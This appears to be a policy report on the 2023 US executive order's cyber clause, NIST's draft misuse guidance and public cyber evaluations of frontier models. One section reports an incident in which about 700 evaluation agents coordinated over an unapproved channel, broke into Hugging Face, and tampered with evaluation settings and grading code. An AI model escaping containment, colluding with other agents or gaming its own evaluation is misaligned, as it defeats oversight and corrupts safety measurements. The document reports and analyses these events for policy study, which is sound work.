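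AISI's first draft already recommended estimating marginal risk, or how much a model would help an attacker "compared to alternative resources that are available to that actor". But this was one of dozens of recommendations, and several commenters wanted it to govern the whole document. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, pointed out that another Commerce Department agency, NTIA, had just adopted marginal risk in its report on open-weight models. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software and information industry, quoted the same report. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argued that the draft would burden open models more heavily than alternatives with similar risks and benefits. Scholars at Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, asked AISI to affirm that its advice should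 not discourage open releases "absent evidence of marginal risk".

Open developers cared so much because they cannot do some of what AISI recommended, such as monitoring users or withdrawing a model. A careful open developer might never release a capable model if every hacking ability counted as a risk to manage. But if only added risk counts, an open model that hacks no better than those already online needs few extra precautions.

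Marginal risk has a weakness, however, because the baseline moves. The second draft tells developers to compare a new model with tools attackers already have, including "existing models". If each new model let attackers do 10 percent more damage than the last, no single release would look alarming, but ten in a row would multiply the damage by about 2.6. A developer could guard against this by also comparing its model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date, but AISI did not recommend this comparison.

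### Attackers, and three ways to help them

Appendix E defines cyber misuse as using a model "to assist with or automate" malicious offensive activity. This definition is much broader than the order's cyber clause and covers phishing, which the clause left out.

Developers cannot predict what every hacker will do with a model, so AISI suggests grouping attackers by motive and sophistication, as security companies already do. Government hackers may want to spy or sabotage, while criminals may want to hold data for ransom or steal trade secrets. Within each group, some attackers use zero-days and write their own tools, and others rely on simple methods and ready-made software. AISI also lists brokers who sell zero-days or network access, politically motivated "hacktivists", and individuals who just want to cause harm.

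A developer then writes a threat profile, which links a type of attacker to the chain of tasks in an attack, the tasks a model could help with, and the resulting harm. One ability can appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service would both want a model that finds software flaws, but they would use it on different targets and do different kinds of damage.

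AISI describes three ways in which a model could increase attacks:

- **Automation** lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources, for example by having a model customize malware for each victim.
- **Attainment** makes attacks more likely to succeed. Zero-days are expensive to develop and personalized phishing emails take time to write, so many attackers make do with something worse.
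- **Accessibility** increases the number of people who can attack at all, for example if a model can reliably coach a beginner through every stage.

The appendix recommends looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold a group of attackers back, and for targets that are safe only because they are not worth an expert's time. A skilled hacker would not spend a week breaking into a small cinema's ticketing site to steal a few hundred dollars. If a model could do the job for a few dollars, thousands of small businesses would become worth robbing. Past disasters are another guide. Several of the costliest cyberattacks were worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, so a model that could write a good worm deserves attention.

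The details of a scenario determine which abilities matter. Finding a common flaw in a website is far easier than finding a flaw in a well-defended operating system, although both count as "vulnerability discovery". It also matters how often the model can fail without jeopardizing the attack, which is far more often on a private copy of a program than on a closely watched network.

### Working out the added risk

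Risk analysts often multiply the harm an event would cause by its likelihood. AISI thought this would be hard for everyday cybercrime, since there are too many attacks to estimate the likelihood of each. It suggested starting from the harm that a type of attack already causes and asking how much a model would scale it up.

Its example is a model that automates a task taking up 20 percent of an attacker's time. Suppose an attack takes a criminal 10 hours, two of them spent customizing malware. If a model takes over the customizing, each attack takes eight hours, and the criminal can attempt five in a 40-hour week instead of four. That is a 25 percent increase. In general, if a model automates a share *s* of the work,

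number of attacks = old number ÷ (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 0.2, the number of attacks is 1.25 times the old one. If harm rises in proportion, the new risk is also 1.25 times the baseline, so the marginal risk is 0.25 of the baseline. The last manual steps are so important under this formula because going from 80 to 90 percent automation doubles the number of attacks, from five times the old number to ten.

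AISI did the calculation only for automation. The table below uses invented figures to illustrate what happens when a model also improves attainment and accessibility.

| | Without the model | With the model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group each year (automation) | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Share that succeed (attainment) | 10% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Number of criminal groups (accessibility) | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |
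| Successful attacks each year | 400 | 660 | 1.65 |

The added risk is 0.65 of the baseline. Adding the three increases gives 0.55, which is too low because the ten new groups also benefit from the automation and the higher success rate. If a successful attack costs its victim $50,000 on average, total losses rise from $20 million to $33 million a year.

As AISI acknowledged, real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Attackers probably hit the easiest targets first, so each additional target may be harder to break into. If the ten extra attempts per group succeeded only half as often as the others, the overall factor in the illustration would fall from 1.65 to about 1.49. But cheaper attacks could also attract more attackers. If the number of groups grew to 150 instead of 110, the overall factor would be 2.25. Because the three factors influence each other, a developer that estimates them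 separately and multiplies them could get a result that is too high or too low.

The example also leaves out defenders. If they used the same model to fix flaws and cut the success rate to 8 percent, the factor in the original illustration would drop to 1.1. AISI knew that defensive uses might offset offensive ones, but thought researchers did not yet understand when that would happen.

Even the baseline is hard to estimate. AISI wanted it to include the cost of defenses and indirect losses, such as sales lost while a company's systems are down. Some harms, such as damage to national security or privacy, have no obvious price. For rare disasters, AISI suggested returning to the traditional method of multiplying the harm by the increase in its likelihood. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack on a power grid rose from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, the marginal risk would be $50 million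 a year. Those percentages would come from experts' judgment and past cases, so the answer would be less precise than it looks.

This part of the appendix answered a complaint from Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, that the first draft told developers to estimate risk without saying how. The second draft gives a method, but to use it, a developer must know what share of an attacker's work a model can take over, and most cyber tests do not measure that directly.

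### Measuring what a model can do

Evaluators have one advantage in testing for cyber abilities, which is that a model can attack real software on an isolated machine without hurting anyone. Appendix E describes three main kinds of automated test:

- **Known-vulnerability tests.** Evaluators give the model code with flaws they already know about, either historical ones or ones they planted, and check how many it finds.
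- **Capture-the-flag tasks.** Evaluators hide a piece of data, the flag, on a vulnerable computer. The model passes if it finds the flag and submits it within a set number of messages.
- **Cyber ranges.** Evaluators build a practice network and see whether the model can move from one machine to another, keep its access, and evade common defenses.

Many capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions for students or professionals. Their designers wanted small, entertaining puzzles with a solution, whereas real software is large and may have no flaw to find. A high score therefore does not show how dangerous a model would be in the real world. A low score can be more informative, because a model that cannot solve a puzzle that takes an expert an hour is unlikely to manage a real job that takes an expert a week. That is one reason AISI recommended human baselines, such as the time experts need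 for each task.

By the same reasoning, developers can start with cheap tests that are easier than a real attack, such as spotting a serious flaw in a short piece of code. If the model fails, they have some evidence that it is not dangerous. If it passes, or the result is unclear, they should run more expensive and realistic tests. The most realistic test in Appendix C is an authorized attempt to break into a real computer system. Evaluators can also run an "uplift study", in which people attempt a task with the model's help, to measure how much faster they find and exploit flaws.

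A good set of tests needs to cover different kinds of flaws, because a model that finds errors in how programs manage memory may be useless at finding design flaws in a login system. It also needs a range of difficulty, because once models solve every task, evaluators can no longer tell from the tests whether a new model is better. Evaluators can add levels of difficulty by varying how much they tell the model about the flaw.

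Elicitation can change the result as much as the choice of test. It means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, because attackers will do the same. AISI's advice amounts to four steps:

1. Set aside practice tasks that resemble the real test but do not overlap with it.
2. Try different prompts, scaffolding and tools on the practice tasks, and read the transcripts to see why the model fails.
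3. Run the real test with the setup that worked best.
4. Estimate how much more people will get out of the model after its release, and allow for that when interpreting the score.

The separate practice tasks keep evaluators from tuning their setup to the answers. The tools can be ordinary, such as a debugger for stepping through a program or a decompiler for turning finished software back into readable code. A human expert would use them, so a model tested without them may look weaker than it is. Companies had to report red-team results under the 2023 order, and a record of these steps would also have helped officials judge how hard the testers had tried.

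Evaluators must also decide how much computing power to use. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. At $2 an attempt, those 50 attempts would cost an attacker $100. The attacker would need to be able to tell which attempt succeeded, which is usually possible with an exploit, and the failures would have to go unnoticed. AISI suggested recording costs and, where it makes sense, giving different models equal budgets. Ordinary criminals could afford to reproduce a result that costs $100, but at $1 million the concern is mostly governments.

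Contamination raises scores without any gain in ability. Many cyber tests use public material, and people who solve capture-the-flag puzzles often publish their solutions. A model may have been trained on these solutions, or may look them up if it has internet access during the test. AISI recommended private test material and asked developers to respect "canary strings", unusual text that marks a file as test data so that developers can exclude it from training.

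AISI admitted that no evaluator can reproduce the months that thousands of attackers and security researchers spend adapting a model to new tasks after its release. It said better ways of estimating the resulting gap "are still needed". In January 2025, few tests simulated a whole network or measured deception of human victims. The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step company network is an example of a whole-network test.

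### Why refusals are a weak defense

Refusal training is hard to apply in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A programmer and a thief might use identical wording to ask a model to check a ticketing program for flaws. An attacker can also describe a phishing email as an outreach email, or ask for several harmless-looking pieces of code and assemble them into malware. AISI concluded that developers may be unable to block all such requests "without also blocking certain benign use cases". It still saw value in refusing openly malicious requests, as long as developers did not rely on that alone.

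Other safeguards use more context. A company that offers a model through its own service can require accounts and monitor each customer's behavior over time. Hundreds of questions about breaking into different hospitals are stronger evidence of misuse than one question about a login system, though a professional tester hired by those hospitals might produce a similar record. AISI also suggested making some outputs less useful for deception, for example by putting a visible mark on AI-generated video of a real person.

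Appendix E suggests giving defenders access first to models that are very good at finding software flaws. This idea drew fresh attention in 2026. The company that makes the cinema's ticketing software, for example, might get the model a month before the public. The company could then find the negative-number flaw, write a patch, and send it to every cinema before a thief could use the model to find the same flaw.

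AISI acknowledged that giving defenders a head start has limits. Organizations take time to adopt new defensive tools, and many are slow to install patches. Many old systems can no longer be patched, so finding their flaws does not help their owners fix them. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what changed. A month's head start therefore helps a company that updates its software automatically far more than a hospital with a 15-year-old scanner. The head start also depends on keeping the model from attackers during that month. The people most interested in misusing a hacking model may be skilled enough to steal it, so AISI told developers to plan for attackers including governments.

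Most of these measures stop working once a developer publishes the weights. Appendix B therefore suggests offering a model through a controlled service to learn about its effects before publishing the weights.

### What commenters asked for

Industry groups mainly complained that the first draft asked for things nobody knew how to do. SIIA wanted AISI to supply technical guidance for each practice or else label the practice "aspirational". The AI Alliance said NIST should call for research into safety methods instead of presuming that developers could use methods "that do not yet exist". In a new footnote to the second draft, AISI conceded that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science. But it also changed its definition of an objective from "an aspirational outcome" to "a target outcome", the opposite of what SIIA had asked for.

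The complaint was fair, and the new appendices only partly address it, since AISI itself calls many of the methods "nascent". But developers were releasing models in the meantime, and a rough estimate of a model's hacking ability, with its uncertainties stated, is more useful to them than no estimate until the science improves.

SIIA also worried that voluntary guidance would become law, because Colorado had already written NIST guidance into its AI statute. AISI emphasized that the document was voluntary and its practices were examples, but it could not stop a legislature from writing those practices into law.

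Several groups thought the first draft put too much responsibility on the original developer. The AI Alliance gave the example of a model that summarizes text. Its developer cannot know whether a customer will use it harmlessly, to summarize a restaurant's lunch menu, or harmfully, to summarize threats from a terrorist organization. AISI responded with a section on what other groups can do, which suggests, for example, that cloud companies help protect weights and that websites hosting models watch for misuse. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the changes on marginal risk and the supply chain support that claim.

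The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context, address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents, provide a way to report incidents, and tailor its advice to open and closed models. Both drafts already recommended sharing reports of misuse with incident databases, and the second discussed open models more. Appendix E covers agents that carry out a whole attack, but not misuse that spreads from one agent to another.

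Schuett and colleagues mostly wanted the guidance to be more specific. They proposed listing models trained with more than 10^26 operations as likely to be in scope, and setting higher expectations for the developers of those models than for others. AISI did not adopt the threshold. This was reasonable for guidance about hacking, because compute is only loosely related to cyber ability, but it left developers to decide whether their models were covered.

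They also objected to making release decisions by comparing a risk estimate with a risk threshold. They argued that estimates of harm were too unreliable and that developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as a given result on a hacking test that requires certain safeguards. AISI moved in this direction by asking developers to match safeguards to expected abilities, but it also dropped the instruction to define an unacceptable level of risk. The Center for AI Policy asked in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that companies set that level before they measure anything. A company that waits for the results can always decide that its own model falls just below the level. The two requests are compatible, because a company can commit to a capability threshold in advance.

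The GovAI proposal most directly relevant to cyber risk was that companies should warn the government before releasing a model that could greatly increase criminals' hacking abilities, so that officials could put more resources into defense. The second draft says companies may share sensitive documentation only with national security authorities, but it does not recommend an advance warning. AISI could easily have added that recommendation, and without it the advice on giving defenders a head start is incomplete.

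Reactions to the second draft were more positive. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a marked improvement" in its comments (CDT (2025)) but wanted more use of independent experts, who have less interest in a favorable result than employees do. For red teams, this would have restored something AISI had weakened. CDT also wanted social scientists involved, since they can study who is likely to launch large cyberattacks and how those people behave, which matters as much to a threat profile as the model's skill does.

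CDT also asked AISI to explain the purpose of each document it wanted companies to write, and warned that monitoring for misuse should not mean reading everyone's conversations. AISI had already told developers in the draft to maintain users' privacy, but CDT wanted it to recommend specific techniques that show the developer only anonymous, combined data. These techniques work for finding broad patterns, but to block a particular hacker's account, a developer eventually has to look at that account.

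The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a security think tank, suggested treating an AI model as a possible insider threat, in case autonomous agents drift from their assigned task or work together to get around controls. AISI could have called this out of scope because both drafts are about people who deliberately misuse models, but the defenses overlap. Restricting and logging access to sensitive systems helps against both rogue programs and rogue employees. The institute also proposed a practice of checking whether misuse detection works and learning from the cases it misses. The draft already recommended periodic checks of detection systems, but the proposal would have extended them to responses and safeguards.

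The Center for AI Policy similarly asked that companies disclose security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. If someone steals the weights of a model that can write exploits, defenders need to know before the first attack.

### An unfinished document

AISI released the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order behind it. Comments were open until March 15, but AISI never published a response to them. NIST last updated its announcement on February 4, 2025. On March 27, 2026, the page still listed the document as a draft open for comment, with no mention of a final version or a withdrawal. That is the latest dated evidence from NIST, so in late 2026 the guidance is best treated as a draft that NIST left unfinished.

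## Which models would have met the cyber clause

Probably no model met the cyber clause while the 2023 order was in force. Claude Mythos Preview is the first model with good evidence on every element of the clause. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, more than 14 months after Trump revoked the order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra met the clause more clearly later that year.

The entries below are judgments from public test results. "Powerful" means capable of the serious harm that section 3(k) set as a minimum.

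| Model or system | Finds and exploits flaws | Automated | Wide range of targets | Powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Finds some, exploits few | No | No | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (late 2024) | On easier practice tasks | Yes, on those tasks | Not shown | No |
| Big Sleep (late 2024) | Finds | Largely | Not shown | No |
| AI Cyber Challenge finalists (2025) | Finds and patches | Yes | Probably | Not tested |
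| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (late 2026) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

### 2023 and 2024

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired outside security experts to test it. The model's system card, which describes its tests and risks, reported that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of source code but was poor at building exploits for them. An expert could save time by using it, but would still have to do the difficult part of an attack. GPT-4 therefore had a limited ability to discover vulnerabilities and very little ability to exploit them, and the clause mentions both.

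The US and UK safety institutes tested two stronger models in late 2024, under voluntary agreements with their developers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it that October, and published the results in November. They said their cyber tests focused particularly on "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which is the wording of section 3(k)(ii). Their December report on OpenAI's o1 contains the same sentence. These two reports are therefore the closest thing to a public government test of models against the cyber clause while it applied.

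UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately so the models were less likely to have seen the answers. Experts rated the skill each task required, from that of a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with no security training, to that of a cybersecurity expert. An "apprentice" on this scale has one to three years of professional experience. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. In both tests, a model worked alone in a virtual environment with ordinary security tools, and was counted as solving a task if at least one of its 10 attempts succeeded.

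| Share of tasks solved | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK tasks, non-expert level | 52% | 90% | 79% |
| UK tasks, apprentice level | 0% | 36% | 36% or 46% |
| Cybench | 27.5% | 32.5% | 45% |

The report on o1 gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46 percent in the summary and 36 percent in the detailed results. That level has only 13 tasks, so the difference is about one task. The same report gives Sonnet 46 percent at apprentice level and 35 percent on Cybench, slightly higher than its scores in the November report. Small gaps between the two models therefore mean little, though both were clearly ahead of GPT-4o on the UK tasks.

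Cybench also records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task in the original competition. None of the five models in the December comparison solved any of the 16 tasks that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes. o1 solved three tasks that no other model could, but all three were cryptography puzzles.

The UK testers also helped Sonnet with tasks it had failed, to see how much assistance it needed. In one difficult task, the model consistently found two of three flaws but could not exploit the crucial one, even with hints. In an easier task, it did not produce a working exploit even after the testers told it which approach would work and supplied part of the code. Sonnet failed all eight tasks that required apprentice-level skill or higher in planning and carrying out an attack.

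The 2024 models had automated some discovery and exploitation, but they were not "powerful" because they could not threaten a well-run company, let alone a country. The tests do not completely rule out that someone could have "easily modified" them to reach that level, since the institutes had the models for a limited time, tried simple scaffolding, and spent much less than a human expert would have cost. Wei and colleagues raised a smaller model's score by about 40 percent of its starting value. If better scaffolding and retraining had produced the same relative gain for o1, its score on apprentice-level tasks would have risen from 46 to 64 percent, but those tasks are meant for people near the start of their careers.

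In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into phones, browsers and many other products. Google DeepMind built the agent with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. The researchers gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. They reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw reached an official release.

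Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software was an advance on solving puzzles. But it was a single flaw, and the researchers thought that a fuzzer designed for the same target would probably have been at least as effective. The finding comes close to a "wide range" of targets if that means many victims, but not if it means many kinds of system.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a two-year contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of code from open-source projects, into which the organizers had inserted 70 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

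This is good evidence of automation, because the teams could not intervene once the final began. The variety of projects also satisfies "wide range" better than Big Sleep's single discovery did. The contest provides less evidence about exploitation. To show that a flaw was real, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, typically crashing the program. An attacker usually needs to do much more than that, and DARPA awarded no points for going further.

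It is also unclear which "AI model" an official would have been judging. The finalists combined commercial language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools, so some of their success came from software that section 3(k) did not cover. An official could reasonably have asked whether the underlying models could turn these discoveries into exploits, but the contest could not have shown this.

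By then there was some evidence that models were improving at the other half of the work. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, one model could complete most of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest that Anthropic's researchers described was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

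The model could also exploit what it found. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) reported that the model needed no human intervention after the first prompt, whereas earlier models had rarely turned a flaw into an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried Anthropic most. Mythos Preview could turn individual flaws into partial exploits and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic therefore gave access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

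UK AISI's independent tests support Anthropic's assessment of its own model. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73 percent of the time. It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. An OpenAI model soon reached a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

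The simulated network was an easy target in some respects because nobody was monitoring it, it lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on that network's ordinary office computers before its skill with the equipment could be tested. UK AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

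That uncertainty affects "powerful" more than any other word in the clause. Although a narrow reading would require operations that can defeat strong defenses, section 3(k) required only a serious risk, which a model can pose without being able to break into a network as well defended as the Pentagon's. Many hospitals and local governments are poorly defended, and they use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in all the major browsers and operating systems has a wide range of targets on either reading of that phrase. On balance, Mythos Preview would have met the cyber clause.

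Project Glasswing reduced the danger to the public, but restricting access to a model did not take it outside the definition.

### The December 2026 test

UK AISI spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak path for the model to find in earlier simulations, but it left none in this one. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a network designed to be secure.

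The models received only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models did so in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) give the details:

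| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

An unrelated equipment fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row is a strong result but doesn't establish that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

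How the models succeeded matters as much as the score. They formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that UK AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulations. Installing patches makes a model that only applies known techniques less dangerous, but a model that can do original research may still find a way into a mostly well-secured network.

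The test had several limitations, and some of them made the task easier:

- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, although they had no passwords.
- The network had automated protection on individual machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
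- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

Because of the setup error, the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. The institute plans to test the two separately. There were also no defenders, so the test didn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. On the other hand, according to Thesis9, the institute called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Nobody guided the models, and more money or better scaffolding might have improved their results.

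UK AISI also tested the models without their cyber safeguards. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but testing without safeguards is correct for section 3(k), which applied regardless of them. Safeguards can make a large difference. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, the deployed GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

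The "wide range" element needs evidence from more than one simulated company. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding zero-days in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty ratings are rough, but the results cover varied real systems, as a test of "wide range" should.

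OpenAI classified both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and UK AISI said its results supported that classification. A model reaches this level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The Zero Energy result supports classification under the second criterion. The first criterion is closer to the cyber clause but considerably stricter, since the clause did not require hardened targets, critical systems or the complete absence of human help.

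The evidence was therefore stronger for the Astra models on "powerful" and for Mythos Preview on "wide range". At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, which a criminal gang could afford. Even if most of the attacks failed because real companies have staff watching for intruders, the successful ones could do serious damage. It is hard to see how an official could have concluded that a model like this fell outside the clause.

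### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all of these tests, the model attacked what its testers told it to attack. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not intended this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

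Some agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to a company account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five of them ran commands on its research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The break-in would have counted as evidence under the cyber clause, even though nobody requested it. The test in section 3(k) was how well a model performs at a dangerous task, and an attack can demonstrate that ability whether or not anyone intended harm or gave the order. The clause is still an awkward fit for these events, because its drafters seem to have had a human attacker in mind. It describes the model as "enabling" an operation, and the next sentence of the definition is about safeguards against misuse by "users".

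The strength of that evidence depends on what the agents did, because a successful break-in doesn't always require much skill. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of these cases they used basic means such as exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Logging in with a publicly exposed password involves little vulnerability discovery. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, so it should not count as evidence about that model.

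The order's third danger, evasion of human control or oversight, seems a better description of what went wrong. The agents left the environment that was meant to contain them, coordinated through a channel their developers had not approved, and tampered with the system evaluating them. But section 3(k) covered evasion only "through means of deception or obfuscation", which leaves out an agent that openly ignores a boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found reckless behavior but no attempt at concealment in four of the company's own incidents. Those cases would probably fall outside the third danger as written, even though the models broke into other people's systems.

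The agents' change to the evaluation settings at Hugging Face comes closest to deception, because it could give evaluators a false picture of the agents' abilities. It counts as deception only if the agents were trying to mislead someone, not just to get a higher score. An official could have avoided the question by relying on both clauses, or on the words "such as by", which made the listed dangers only examples. A model that can hack and does so without permission plainly poses a serious risk. The definition would still have been better without the words about deception, because loss of control is dangerous whether or not the agents hide it.

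### Was the definition premature?

One argument is that the cyber clause was premature. Biden signed the order in October 2023, and the first model that clearly met the clause appeared 29 months later, when the order was no longer in force. UK AISI wrote in April 2026 that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". On this view, the government defined a class that no model yet belonged to, and had no test that could show when one did.

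Critics can also say that the drafters, writing so early, guessed wrong about the form the danger would take. They did not foresee hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody wanted. They also concentrated on vulnerabilities and exploits, whereas many attackers have found AI useful for simpler tasks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said in November 2026 it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and it largely blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models, rather than the most advanced models.

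This is a fair criticism of the emphasis on powerful models, but less so of the words "discovery and exploitation", because finding out which organizations still have an old flaw and then using it can count as both. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, used nearly the same terms as the order when he said that long-tolerated flaws can now be "discovered and exploited at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

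The argument that there was good reason to adopt the definition early rests on how quickly models improved and how badly even specialists predicted the pace. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then improved even faster than that, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. The institute also expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but it was solved the first time anyone used it.

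If Biden had waited until a model met the definition, the government would have had little time to act. Mythos Preview came only 16 months after the o1 report, which recorded apprentice-level scores. The Commerce Department took almost 11 months after the order just to propose a permanent reporting rule, and had not finished it four months later. Officials would have been drafting the first version of that rule while the model was already finding flaws in every major browser.

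The drafters were also right to put this danger in a definition of general-purpose models. The Decoder reports UK AISI's view that cyber ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy. A rule covering only models built for hacking would have missed both Mythos Preview and Astra.

On the whole, it was useful to have the definition early. Its main consequence was a duty to report, which was a small burden to impose before any model was dangerous. The stronger criticism is that the government was slow to build the tests needed to apply the definition. In late 2024, its public evidence on the cyber clause consisted mainly of 40 competition puzzles and 47 tasks borrowed from the British. These were enough to show that o1 did not yet have powerful hacking ability, but few were hard enough to identify a model that did.

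## What ended with the revocation and what did not

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, ending the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model and the duty to report on such models. The government's voluntary testing of AI models continued, and several other parts of Biden's policy had never taken effect. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Commerce Department probably lost early notice of the training run and a guaranteed account of how the company protected the weights. Even under the order, the department might not have learned about the model's hacking ability any sooner.

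### Two orders in four days

Executive Order 14148, which Trump signed on January 20, 2025, revoked the AI order in a single line. It rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the text published by the Federal Register (2025), the AI order comes between one on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions connected with the West Bank. The statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI.

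The same order required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all government actions taken under the 78 documents and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. It also required the National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

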